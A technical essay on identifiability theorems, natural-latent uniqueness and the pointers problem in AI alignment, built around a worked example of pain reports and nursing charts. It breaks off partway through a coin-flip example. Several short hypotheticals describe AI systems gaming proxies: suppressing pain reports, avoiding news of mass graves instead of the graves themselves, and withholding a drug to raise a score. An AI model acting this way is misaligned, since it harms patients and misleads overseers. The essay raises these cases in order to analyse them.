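# Recovered latent variables and human values: what identifiability theorems and natural-latent uniqueness leave undetermined

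## What is recovered, and what it means to attach a value to it

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model contains but nobody observes directly. Modellers include it because it helps explain what they do observe. Psychologists posit intelligence to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and physicists use temperature to summarize the motion of gas molecules. Neural networks also form latents, in the activations between input and output.

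Two bodies of theory give conditions under which different models must contain matching latents. Identifiability theorems, from statistics, establish when the distribution of the observations determines the latents, exactly or up to transformations such as reordering and rescaling. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) sets out the theory of natural latents, a kind of latent for which any two versions determine each other. Both bear on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want, because most of what people want concerns latents. Someone who wants a patient to suffer less cares about the pain itself, which only the patient can observe. To help, an AI needs a variable in its own model that matches that pain.

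### Same predictions, different latents

The observables, written X, are the variables that both the human's model and the AI's model predict, such as pixel values, answers on a form, or entries in a log. A generative model specifies how to produce them. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) analyses models that produce X by drawing a latent value Z from a prior distribution, passing it through a function f called the generator, and adding noise. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over X, which one can compare with the data. Inference estimates which Z probably produced an observed X.

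Latents in this sense include ordinary objects as well as hidden quantities like intelligence. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a 2026 introduction to Wentworth and Lorell's approach, counts a particular ball as a latent. The eye receives only light and the hand only pressure, and from these a person infers a single object that will bounce if dropped.

Two models can produce the same distribution of X from different latents. The simplest case is a rotation. Let Z be a pair of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, plotted as a point in the plane. A cloud of such points is round, so it looks the same after a 30-degree rotation. Now take a second model whose latents are the rotated points and whose generator rotates them back before doing what the first model's generator does. Both models produce the same distribution of X, so no amount of data can distinguish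 them, even though the first coordinate stands for something different in each.

W. V. O. Quine held the general version of this, the thesis of underdetermination, which says that theories can agree on every possible observation and still differ in the unobserved things they posit. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) imagined switching the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new text contradicts the old one, since it affirms of "electrons" what the old one denies, but it makes the same predictions. Adeel (2015), in *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination*, reports that Quine agreed with the layman that this is one theory with two names exchanged. Quine counted two formulations as the same theory if they are empirically equivalent and some reinterpretation of their terms makes them logically equivalent.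 Empirically equivalent theories with no such reinterpretation are real rivals, which Bergström, in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, calls irreconcilable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts Bas van Fraassen's example of a different kind of gap. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Anyone who cared about that velocity would care about a latent that no observation could provide evidence about.

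Real networks can produce identical outputs while differing in internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so that each network draws one picture. An open-ended evolutionary search produced the first network, which draws a skull, and ordinary gradient training fitted the second to the same picture. When the researchers drew the activity of each hidden neuron as an image, they found that the evolved network had a fairly modular structure, while the trained one had split single features into disconnected pieces and tangled separate features together. This is a toy setting, and hidden neurons are not quite the same thing as the latents of a probabilistic model.

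Wentworth and Lorell still think that different models largely converge by default. They note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if child and parent had unrelated concepts, and that researchers keep finding human-interpretable structure in neural networks. But this tendency doesn't guarantee that models agree on any particular variable, so someone about to attach a value to one needs to know what could still be wrong with it.

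### The pointers problem

John Wentworth (2020) argued in *The Pointers Problem* that human values take latent variables as their inputs. He models a person as a Bayesian agent that has a causal model of the world and a utility function over the variables in that model, and that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Most of those variables are not observable, so the utility function depends mostly on latents. It depends on their actual values, not on the agent's estimates of them. For example, a person may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, whether or not news ever comes.

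Sense data cannot replace the latents. A smile may be a rictus grin, and nobody can collect another person's inner experience as data, as *the pointers problem distilled* stresses. Wentworth's main example is an AI that shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when they notice mass graves in the pictures, which would mostly be in news photographs. They don't mark down worlds where the killing left no trace in the pictures. An AI fitted to those rankings ends up avoiding news coverage of mass graves rather than the mass graves themselves. A hospital system fitted to patients' pain reports could similarly learn to suppress the reports.

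The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latents in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth sees a dilemma for the AI, which may predict badly if it adopts the person's model but may have no definition of the latents the person cares about if it keeps its own. A person can also value latents that have no counterpart anywhere, such as the happiness of ghosts.

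A reviewer of the post objected that people do not have a fixed world-model, because they learn. The reviewer's alternative starts from a coarse model whose states carry the rewards. Every detailed hypothesis about the world includes a map from its states to the coarse ones, and a detailed state has the same value as the coarse state it maps to. A discovery about nerve fibres then changes the detailed hypothesis but does not change "pain" in the coarse model. This removes much of the puzzle about how values can survive a change of theory. But it assumes the map, which is missing for an AI with its own latents.

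A capable AI may know perfectly well what people mean by "pain" without having goals that refer to the right thing. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the system has to connect its own goals to its own representation of the concept, and keeping track of the concept as something humans talk about is not enough. So a person or a training process must still pick out the variable.

### Three definitions

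A function is invertible if different inputs always give different outputs, so the output determines the input. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is invertible, but squaring is not, because 2 and −2 both give 4.

An equivalence class is the set of all things that count as the same for some purpose. For example, 1/2, 2/4 and 3/6 all belong to the class of fractions equal to one half. Two versions of a latent count as the same when they differ only by transformations that a theorem leaves undetermined. In the rotation example, the class contains every rotated version of the coordinates. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) define a family of models as identifiable up to an equivalence if any two members that give the observables the same distribution fall into the same equivalence class.

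Conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), is the average number of bits still needed to specify Y once X is known, or the average of −log₂ P(y|x) over all pairs of values. Specifying a roll of a fair die takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. If we already know whether the roll was odd or even, three faces remain and it takes only about 1.58 bits. The order of the variables matters. The roll determines whether the number is even, so the conditional entropy of odd-or-even given the roll is 0. In general, H(Y|X) = 0 exactly when Y is a function of X, so Wentworth and Lorell count Y as "nearly a function of" X when H(Y|X) is small. When H(Y|X) and H(X|Y) are both 0, each variable determines the other, and the two are informationally isomorphic.

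### A patient, a report and a chart

The example used throughout is a patient whose pain level P is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so that P carries 2 bits. The two observables are the patient's report, X1, and the nurse's chart, X2. The report contains P and some private noise, such as the choice of words, that appears nowhere else. The chart contains P and the dose D of a drug, which only the chart records. Anyone can read P exactly from either document, because neither the noise nor the dose obscures it. The example assumes that D is independent of P and of the noise in the report. In a real ward the dose would almost certainly depend on the pain, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic.

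The human wants less pain. This is a value claim, a judgement of better or worse stated as a function of a latent variable, here P.

In the continuous version, pain p and dose d are real numbers, and the AI receives an image x = g(p, d), such as a video frame of the patient beside an infusion pump. The function g is invertible, so the image determines both p and d. Writing down an exact real number would take infinitely many bits, so this version uses functions instead of entropy.

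In both versions the AI learns its own latent, Λ, from the observables alone. It never receives a variable labeled P or p.

### The right information, and how to read it

Suppose the AI's latent takes only two values, "no pain" and "some pain". Knowing it leaves an average of about 1.19 of the 2 bits of P unspecified. The latent has the same value at pain levels 1 and 3, so a treatment that lowers a patient's pain from 3 to 1 leaves it unchanged, and no interpretation of the latent can recover the difference. The AI has failed to find the right information. It avoids this failure when P is a function of Λ, that is, when H(P|Λ) = 0.

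Such a loss can happen before any learning starts. Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Identifiability*, group all the states of the world that give the same distribution of observations. A task is solvable in principle only if its correct answer is the same for every state within each group. Their example is an idealised camera whose images of corridors of different depths are identical. When two equally likely states are in the same group but have different correct answers, the best possible rule is wrong half the time. Repeating the same kind of observation does not improve on that, though a different sensor might.

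Suppose that the AI's latent is Λ = 3 − P. Λ contains all the information about pain, since each value of Λ corresponds to exactly one value of P. But an AI instructed to minimize Λ will maximize pain. There are 24 ways to assign the numbers 0 to 3 to the four pain levels, and models using any of them can make identical predictions about reports and charts. The observables alone therefore cannot show which assignment the AI uses. To interpret the latent, someone must also know the function that turns Λ back into P.

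In the continuous version, suppose the AI recovers two coordinates, z1 = p + d and z2 = p − d. Pain is exactly half their sum. But an engineer who took z1 for the pain coordinate, perhaps because it rises whenever pain rises, would build a system that can improve its score by withholding the drug.

Jiao and colleagues make a related distinction between information that never reached the observations and information that a representation holds in a form that is hard to decode. Knowing how to read a latent is a further matter. In the example of the reversed pain scale, P is easy to recover from 3 − P, but only if one knows that the scale is reversed.

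Such relabelings are harmless within a single model, as long as everything that refers to the relabeled parts changes with them. Kori and Russo describe a robot facing a red block and a blue block, and two models of the scene that store the blocks in opposite slots. The two models can lead to the same predictions and decisions if the list of which action moves which block is swapped too. A human's value claim is outside the AI's model and is stated in terms of the human's own latent. Relabeling the model therefore doesn't change the claim, and whoever attaches it to Λ has to translate it.

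Judging a recovered latent therefore takes several steps. One first lists every transformation that the relevant identifiability theorem leaves undetermined or, on the other route, checks that the latent is natural and works out what its uniqueness theorem implies. One then compares the two guarantees to see which recovers only the same information and which also fixes the coordinates. Next, one tests whether each remaining ambiguity can turn better into worse in the value claim. Any that can must be removed using labels, shared observations or interventions. Finally, one allows for approximation error, since real data rarely meet any of the conditions exactly, and measures how far trained networks actually recover the same latents.

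## Writing down what an identifiability theorem leaves undetermined

Identifiability theorems usually end in a phrase such as "up to permutation and scaling" or "up to an affine transformation", which describes every transformation by which the AI's latents could still differ from the true ones. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show how to work out the set of these transformations when the generator is invertible (they say "injective").

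### Running one generator forwards and another backwards

Suppose two models fit the same data. The first draws a latent value z from a distribution q and applies the generator f, while the second draws from q′ and applies f′. Take a value z, run it forwards through f to get an observation, and run that observation backwards through f′. The result is the latent value z′ that the second model assigns to the same observation:

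z′ = T(z) = f′⁻¹(f(z))

Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that the two models give the observables the same distribution exactly when T(z) has distribution q′ for z drawn from q. They also show that T is essentially the only map relating the two sets of latents.

A transformation must therefore pass two tests to count as an ambiguity. Some pair of generators in the model class has to produce it when one runs forwards and the other backwards, and it has to turn one permitted latent distribution into another. Write F for the class of generators and Q for the class of latent distributions. If A(F) contains the maps that pass the generator test and A(Q) the maps that pass the distribution test, then the theorem (their Theorem 2.2) is

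ambiguities = A(F) ∩ A(Q)

A modeller can shrink the intersection by restricting the generators, the latent distributions, or both. With no restrictions, it contains every invertible transformation m of the latents. Moran and Aragam (2025) show this in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* by rewriting f(z) as f(m⁻¹(m(z))), so the latents m(z) and the generator f∘m⁻¹ fit the data as well as z and f.

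Besides injectivity, the theorem requires all generators in the class to have the same range. The noise must also be of a known kind that still allows the noise-free distribution to be recovered, which excludes most models with discrete observations. The theorem describes the ambiguity for the class as a whole. The ambiguity at a particular fit may be smaller, because T has to start from that fit's own latent distribution.

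### Rotating pain and dose

The earlier example of rotating two independent normal latents shows both tests at work. Let the latents be pain p and dose d, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and turn the plane clockwise by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are:

u = (p + d)/√2 and v = (d − p)/√2

The variables u and v each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So (u, v) has the same distribution as (p, d), and the rotation passes the distribution test. It also passes the generator test, because the new generator g′(u, v) = g((u − v)/√2, (u + v)/√2) recovers pain and dose before drawing the picture. If g is a linear map or an ordinary neural network, so is g′.

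A patient with pain one standard deviation above average and an average dose now has coordinates of about 0.71 and −0.71. If the dose rises to one standard deviation above average and the pain stays the same, both coordinates change, to about 1.41 and 0, so neither coordinate is pain. Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis, a linear model with standard normal latents.

Uniform distributions remove this indeterminacy, at least for linear generators. The points (p, d) then fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, where the coordinates u and v are no longer independent because u can reach its largest value only when v is 0. Linear independent component analysis (ICA), which models the observables as a linear mixture of independent latents, relies on this effect. Xi and Bloem-Reddy cite a 1994 theorem by Comon, which shows that only the order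 and scale of the latents remain undetermined if the class of latent distributions excludes Gaussians.

Rescaling is an ambiguity in ICA but not in factor analysis. Factor analysis fixes the variance of each latent at 1, so a model that doubles the pain coordinate is outside the model class. ICA learns the latent distributions, so their scale is not fixed.

Comon's result fails when the generator is nonlinear. Suppose the latents, pain and dose, are independent and uniform. We can stretch each coordinate until it is normally distributed, rotate the pair, and squeeze each coordinate back to a uniform one. The new coordinates are still independent and uniform, but each now mixes pain with dose. A flexible generator can undo the change and produce the same data from them, so independence alone does not identify the latents in nonlinear models. Moran and Aragam attribute the classical construction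 behind such results to Darmois.

### The classes and how they nest

Most published theorems identify the latents only up to one of a few standard classes of transformations. In the table, z stands for the true latents and z′ for the learned ones. Π is a matrix that reorders coordinates, and S is a diagonal matrix that rescales them and may flip their signs.

| Remaining ambiguity | Formula | An assumption that leaves it | What a learned coordinate may hold |
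|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact recovery) | z′ = z | Known latent distributions in enough environments | Pain itself |
| Permutation, sign and scale | z′ = ΠSz + c | Linear generator, independent non-Gaussian latents | Pain or dose, in unknown units and direction |
| Permutation and elementwise reparametrization | z′ᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)), each hᵢ invertible | Restrictions on which latents affect which observables, or enough interventions | Any invertible function of pain alone, or of dose alone |
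| Invertible affine map | z′ = Mz + b | Gaussian-mixture latents, piecewise-affine generator | Any weighted sum of pain and dose, plus a constant |
| Invertible map within each block | z′ in block k = Ψₖ(z in block π(k)) | Paired observations that share some latents | Any function of several aspects of pain, free of dose |
| Any invertible map | z′ = m(z) | Injectivity alone | Almost any function of pain and dose |

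Exact recovery is a special case of permutation with sign and scale, which is a special case of both elementwise reparametrization and affine maps. Neither of those last two classes contains the other, so "identifiable up to an affine map" is neither a stronger nor a weaker guarantee than "identifiable up to elementwise reparametrization". For example, cubing the pain coordinate is elementwise but not affine, while replacing p by p + d is affine but not elementwise. A transformation in both classes can only reorder, rescale and shift the coordinates.

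Block maps include elementwise maps, as long as any reordering keeps each block together, but only those affine maps that do not mix variables from different blocks.

### What exact recovery demands

When data come from several known environments that share a generator, T has to pass the distribution test in each one, so adding an environment can shrink the ambiguity but never increase it.

Suppose the modeller knows the distributions of pain and dose in three hospital wards and fixes them in advance. In the first ward, pain and dose are independent standard normals, as before. The second ward is the same except that average pain is one standard deviation higher, and the third is the same as the first except that the average dose is one standard deviation higher. T must preserve all three distributions, so it must also preserve the ratio between any two of their densities. At the point (p,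 d), the second ward's density divided by the first's is exp(p − ½), so T must leave p unchanged. The same argument with the third ward shows that T leaves d unchanged, so T must be the identity, however nonlinear the generator is.

This is an instance of a theorem by Xi and Bloem-Reddy, who call the property strong identifiability. The modeller has to know how much worse the pain is in the second ward, which is a demanding requirement. If the model learns the ward distributions from the data, as the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues does, the same three wards determine these latents only up to an invertible linear map and a shift.

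Xi and Bloem-Reddy's other route to exact recovery fixes one latent distribution and restricts the generator to be triangular. The first observable is then an increasing function of the first latent alone, the second depends on the first two latents and increases with the second, and so on. This leaves no ambiguity, but it makes the first latent an increasing function of whichever observable comes first. If that is the brightness of a corner pixel, any two fits will agree exactly on a latent that may have little to do with pain. Even a guarantee this strong ensures only that all fits agree, and they can recover pain only if the process that produced the images belongs to the model class.

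Exact identifiability also depends heavily on fixing the latent distribution. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves that it fails almost everywhere in the parameter space when that distribution is flexible, because a change in the distribution can offset any sufficiently small change in the other parameters. Fixing the distribution's mean, variance and any finite number of further moments doesn't restore exact identifiability. Even the number of latent dimensions can be ambiguous.

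### Unknown order, direction and scale

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes permutation with elementwise reparametrization as a common standard for causal representation learning, the field that tries to recover causal variables from raw data. Moran and Aragam define "disentanglement" by the same formula. Under this guarantee, some learned coordinate depends only on the pain level p, but it might be p³, −p, or a curve that flattens out at high pain. If the function is continuous, it must rise throughout or fall throughout, so it either keeps the order of pain levels or reverses it. A discontinuous function could scramble the order.

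One way to obtain this class is to restrict which latents affect which observables. The simplest restriction requires every latent to have anchor features, which are observables that depend on it alone. A patch of the image that shows only the patient's face might be an anchor for pain. A weaker restriction, the subset condition, requires only that the set of observables affected by one latent never lies inside the set affected by another.

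In the report and chart example, the subset condition fails because the dose affects only the chart, while pain affects both documents. A model could therefore renumber the doses differently at each pain level, so that dose code 2 means a large dose for a patient in severe pain and a small one for a patient in mild pain. The report would still depend on pain alone, and the chart on both latents. The pain coordinate would not mix in the dose, since the report contains nothing about the dose, but the dose code could not be interpreted without knowing the pain level. Adding a pump log that records only the dose would satisfy the condition.

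*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) combines independent latents with a sparsity assumption, and *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) uses the pattern of dependence between latents and observables. Both identify the latents up to permutation and elementwise functions.

Interventions on the latents can also narrow the ambiguity this far. Moran and Aragam describe results for general nonlinear models that require at least two perfect interventions on each latent, where a perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. In a fully linear model, perfect interventions on single latents leave permutation and scale undetermined. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) stress this limit in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* when they argue that the numerical values of continuous latents have no stable meaning.

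Interventions on the observables are less useful. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) studies causal abstractions, which are high-level causal models that reproduce the effects of interventions on a more detailed system. In its setting, each latent factor summarizes some observables and influences others. The paper proves a reparametrization lemma, which states that one can apply any invertible function to each factor's values, and undo it wherever another mechanism uses that factor, without changing how the observables behave. This holds both when the system runs undisturbed and when someone intervenes on the observables.

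Saulus and colleagues narrow the possible changes of scale by assuming that each factor is a linear function of the observables that feed it, and that each factor has an observable that it alone influences. The only remaining change of scale replaces a factor z with αz + β, where α is not zero. Since α can be negative, the direction of the scale is still undetermined.

### Discrete latents

When latents take finitely many values, an invertible map is a relabeling of the possible states, so we can count the ambiguities. If pain and dose each have four levels, there are 16 joint states and 16!, or about 21 trillion, ways to relabel them. Most of these relabelings mix pain and dose together.

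Zhang and colleagues show that the subset condition, together with the requirement that every observable distinguishes all combinations of the latents affecting it, leaves only relabeling the levels within each latent and swapping the two latents, which gives 24 × 24 × 2 = 1,152 possibilities. Adding a monotonicity condition, under which the observables respond in a known direction to higher levels, leaves two possibilities, which differ only in which latent comes first.

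So discrete latents can have a much smaller ambiguity than continuous ones, and they have no units to get wrong. But monotonicity assumes that a higher report means more pain, which is the information the relabeled pain scale 3 − P lacked. The full theorem also holds only outside a measure-zero set of parameter values, and for two four-level latents it needs at least nine observables.

### Mixtures of pain and dose

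The affine class goes back to *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, by Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022). They assume that the latents follow a Gaussian mixture, a distribution made up of several bell-shaped clusters, and that the generator is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the latent space into regions and applies a different affine map in each. Networks with ReLU activations are piecewise affine.

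For injective generators of this kind, T is also piecewise affine, and the Gaussian mixture forces it to be a single affine map. For example, a map that leaves negative numbers unchanged and doubles positive ones would keep the left half of a standard normal distribution as it was and stretch the right half. The result can't be a Gaussian mixture, because it matches the standard normal only on the negative numbers, and two Gaussian mixtures that agree on any interval agree everywhere.

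For pain p and dose d, an affine map has six free numbers, four in the matrix M and two in the shift b, so the coordinate that an engineer takes for pain may be 2p + 3d − 1. Stronger assumptions leave less undetermined, and Kivva and colleagues present their results as a hierarchy. The weakest result determines only the distribution of the latents, up to an affine map. A stronger one also determines the generator, and a further condition on the latents reduces the ambiguity to permutation, scaling and translation.

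Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, obtains the affine class for generators that need be neither continuous nor injective, so several latent values may produce the same observation. This goes beyond the recipe of running a generator backwards. Wu relies on three conditions instead:

- No affine map except the identity carries the latent mixture onto itself.
- Each affine piece of the generator has a boundary among the observations where it alone appears or disappears.
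- Sending the clusters through the pieces never produces the same Gaussian twice.

Suppose a mixture has two clusters of equal size, one with mild pain and low doses and the other with severe pain and high doses. The mixture can violate the first condition if a reflection swaps the clusters, which is impossible when their sizes differ. The function |z| violates the second condition because both of its pieces begin at zero.

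When the conditions hold, the distribution of latent values given an observation is determined up to one affine map, even if the observation has several possible explanations. The conditions hold with probability one if the parameters are drawn at random without further constraints. But Wu requires equal numbers of observed and latent dimensions, so the theorem doesn't cover an image with thousands of pixels and two latents, whereas the theorem of Kivva and colleagues can. The affine result doesn't require the coordinates to be independent within each cluster. If they are, then under conditions Wu spells out, the affine map reduces to ΠSz + c, which separates the coordinates.

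Block guarantees rule out mixing between groups of latents but allow it within each group. They add nothing new when there are only two latents, so suppose that pain has two aspects, intensity and unpleasantness. Two video frames a second apart, taken just before and just after a nurse changes the pump setting, would share both aspects but show different doses. A model that learns which part of its latents stays constant between such frames might recover a block that depends on pain but not on dose. Intensity and unpleasantness could still be mixed within that block by any invertible map.

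One theorem can also give different guarantees for different blocks of latents. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) recovers one block up to permutation and scaling and another only up to an invertible linear map and a shift. The relevant guarantee is therefore the one for the block that contains the valued latent.

For the widest class in the table, the two models may differ by any invertible map. One such map turns each point in the same round cloud of standardised pain and dose clockwise by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance from the centre. This swirl preserves the distribution, and a flexible generator can undo it. Near the centre, the first learned coordinate is almost exactly pain. At a distance of about 1.57 it equals dose, and at about 3.14 it equals minus pain. The two coordinates together still determine pain and dose, but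 someone who checked the first coordinate only on typical patients could misinterpret it for extreme ones.

### When the noise is unknown too

All of these classes consist of invertible maps, which assumes that the models have the same noise. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example in which the noise differs. In a version about patients, half of the charts read "comfortable" and half read "in distress". In one model, a quarter of patients are in pain, and the chart reads "in distress" for all of them and for a third of the patients without pain. In the other model, half of the patients are in pain and the charts are always correct.

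Both models predict the charts perfectly, but they give different counts of how many people are suffering, and no relabeling turns one into the other. Squires and Ravikumar restore the intersection theorem by requiring every model in the class to apply an injective function and then the same noise process, which must keep different distributions distinct. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) extends their argument to models that condition on observed attributes. Before relying on a class from the table, one should therefore check whether the noise is a known part of the model or whether the model is free to treat evidence of pain as noise.

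### The causal graph

Recovering the latents doesn't determine which of them causes which. Suppose that pain and dose are no longer independent. Half of the patients are in severe pain, and 80% of them get a high dose, compared with 20% of the rest. Half of all patients then get a high dose, and 80% of those are in severe pain. By the chain rule of probability, drawing pain first and then the dose given the pain produces the same joint distribution as drawing the dose first and then the pain given the dose.

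The two graphs predict different outcomes for the same policy. If pain causes the dose, giving every patient a low dose leaves half of them in severe pain. If the dose causes pain, it cuts severe pain to 20%. An AI that recovered the latents perfectly but got the direction of the arrow wrong would expect lower doses to relieve pain.

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independencies. As Zhang and colleagues recall, this happens exactly when the graphs have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of unlinked causes with a common effect. Suppose the dose depends on both pain and body weight, which are otherwise unrelated. Pain and weight are then independent across all patients but generally dependent among patients on the same dose. No other way of directing the two links implies this pattern, so we can infer both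 arrows from the data.

Without such a pattern, the direction has to be determined some other way. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) assumes that the graph and the latents targeted by each intervention are known. Moran and Aragam report that even when the observables are linear in the latents, recovering the graph in general requires at least one intervention on each latent. Soft interventions, which change how a latent responds to its causes without cutting it off from them, reveal only which latents are upstream of which, unless the graph is sparse.

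## Checking that a latent is natural, and what its uniqueness theorem says

Identifiability theorems restrict the generator or the distribution of the latents. The theory of natural latents instead requires two properties of the latent itself, which anyone who knows the latent's joint distribution with two observables can check.

### Two models of the same pair of observables

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, here the human and the AI, who each have a probabilistic model of the observables X1 and X2. Each model has its own latents. The set-up makes two assumptions:

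- Both models give the pair (X1, X2) the same distribution. The agents may disagree about everything else they observe.
- In each model, X1 and X2 are independent once the latents are known, so the latents explain everything that the two observables have in common.

The second assumption is about what each model implies, whether or not the hospital really works that way. The agents must also agree on how to divide their observations into X1 and X2.

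The human wants to know when a latent in their own model is certain to be a function of the AI's latents, whatever those latents are. If it is, the information the human cares about must be somewhere in the AI's model.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between X1 and X2 if they are independent given Λ. For example, the bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second set by looking at the first.

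When mediation holds only approximately, Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They compare the actual distribution of Λ, X1 and X2 with the one that results from drawing Λ first and then drawing each observable separately given Λ. With two observables, this error equals the conditional mutual information I(X1; X2|Λ), the average number of bits that X1 still provides about X2 when Λ is already known:

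ε_med = I(X1; X2|Λ)

A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike, which any small patch of a picture of the bike reveals. The error is the number of bits that remain unknown after looking at one observable, taking the worse of the two:

ε_red = max(H(Λ|X1), H(Λ|X2))

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, exactly or to within stated errors. A mediator must include everything the observables share, and a redundant variable can't include anything that only one of them contains.

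### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The main theorem concerns two latents, which may come from different models. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of Λ, X1 and X2 are independent. But Λ′ is a function of X1 alone and also a function of X2 alone. If Λ′ could still vary with Λ fixed, knowing X1 would reveal Λ′ and so give information about X2, and the two would not be independent. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′, which makes Λ′ a function of Λ.

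For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell manipulate diagrams of conditional independence, but ordinary entropies give the same bound. We begin with the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known, and divide it into what X1 would remove and what would still be left:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′; X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1, Λ)

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), because extra knowledge never increases average uncertainty. By redundancy, that is at most ε_red.

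The other term is the information that X1 and Λ′ share, given Λ. It can only grow if we replace Λ′ by the pair of Λ′ and X2, and the chain rule then splits it in two:

I(Λ′; X1|Λ) ≤ I(X2; X1|Λ) + I(Λ′; X1|X2, Λ)

The first term on the right is the mediation error, ε_med. The second is at most H(Λ′|X2), because X1 can't remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than X2 has left, and this is again at most ε_red. Adding the three pieces gives

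H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The bound on H(Λ′|Λ) applies even when the human has one latent and the AI the other, although two separate models don't specify how their latents vary together. The bound depends only on how each latent relates to the observables, so it holds for every way of combining the two models into a single distribution.

### Smallest, largest and unique

Three consequences follow for a natural latent Λ.

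Λ is the smallest mediator because it is redundant, which means every other mediator determines it and must contain at least as much information. In the ward, pain and dose together also mediate between the report and the chart, but they include the dose, which the report lacks. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this makes natural latents likely to appear in practice, because predicting one observable from another through a narrow channel favors passing on the smallest sufficient summary.

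Λ is also the largest redundant variable. Because it mediates between the observables, it determines every other variable that can be read from each observable alone. For example, each document alone shows whether the patient has any pain, and the pain level P determines that.

Λ is unique up to isomorphism. If the human's latent and the AI's latent are both natural over the same observables, each mediates and is redundant, so the theorem applies in both directions and each is a function of the other. If the conditions hold only approximately, each has low conditional entropy given the other.

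The theorem applies if the human's latent is redundant and the AI's latents, taken together, mediate. The AI's latents don't have to be natural. Someone who only wants patients to have no pain at all could rely on this theorem, even though "some pain" is too coarse to be natural. But the theorem doesn't provide the function that recovers the human's latent, or guarantee that the AI stores that latent as a separate variable.

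### Why a weaker condition would not be enough

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If the human's latent mediates, and is a function of the AI's latents for every set of latents the AI could have under the assumptions, then the human's latent must be natural.

The proof uses the fact that the report, X1, itself mediates between X1 and the chart, X2. Once we know the whole report, the chart can't tell us anything more about it. An AI could therefore use the whole report as its latent and treat the chart as a noisy consequence of it. By the same argument, it could use the whole chart. For the human's latent to be a function of the AI's latent in both cases, it must be a function of the report alone and also of the chart alone, as the redundancy condition requires.

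Suppose the human cares about both pain and dose, perhaps because the drug is addictive. The pair (P, D) mediates, but if the AI's latent is the report, that latent contains no information about the dose. These two documents give the human a guarantee for pain but none for the dose.

The converse has to assume that the human's latent mediates. Otherwise a constant would qualify, since it is trivially a function of everything.

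### Running the check on pain

Checking a proposed latent takes four steps:

1. Choose two observables that both agents predict, and confirm that the agents agree on their joint distribution.
2. Test mediation by computing I(X1; X2|Λ).
3. Test redundancy by computing H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2).
4. Add up the errors. To bound how much of the human's latent the AI's latents leave undetermined, add the mediation error of the AI's latents to the two redundancy errors of the human's latent.

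In the ward, both documents contain P, which carries 2 bits, and only the chart contains the dose. Suppose the dose also has four equally likely levels, so it too carries 2 bits. The table gives the test results for six candidates.

| Candidate latent | I(X1; X2\|Λ) | H(Λ\|report) | H(Λ\|chart) | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain level P | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Reversed scale 3 − P | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
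| "No pain" or "some pain" | 1.19 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Pain and dose together | 0 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Dose alone | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| A constant | 2 | 0 | 0 | No |

P passes because the report and the chart share only the pain level, and both record it exactly. "Some pain" fails mediation because it leaves 1.19 bits of P unspecified. The report and the chart both contain those bits, so each still helps predict the other.

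The reversed scale, 3 − P, passes the check as well as P does, and so do all 24 ways of assigning the numbers 0 to 3 to the pain levels. Conditioning on 3 − P is the same as conditioning on P, and anyone who can read one from a document can compute the other, so the errors are identical. Passing the check therefore provides no evidence about which number stands for severe pain.

### Two batches of coin flips

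Wentworth and Lorell work through an approximate example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips, X1 and X2. Before the first flip, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias is the mediator Λ, with no error, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The redundant variable Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which is the side that came up more often.

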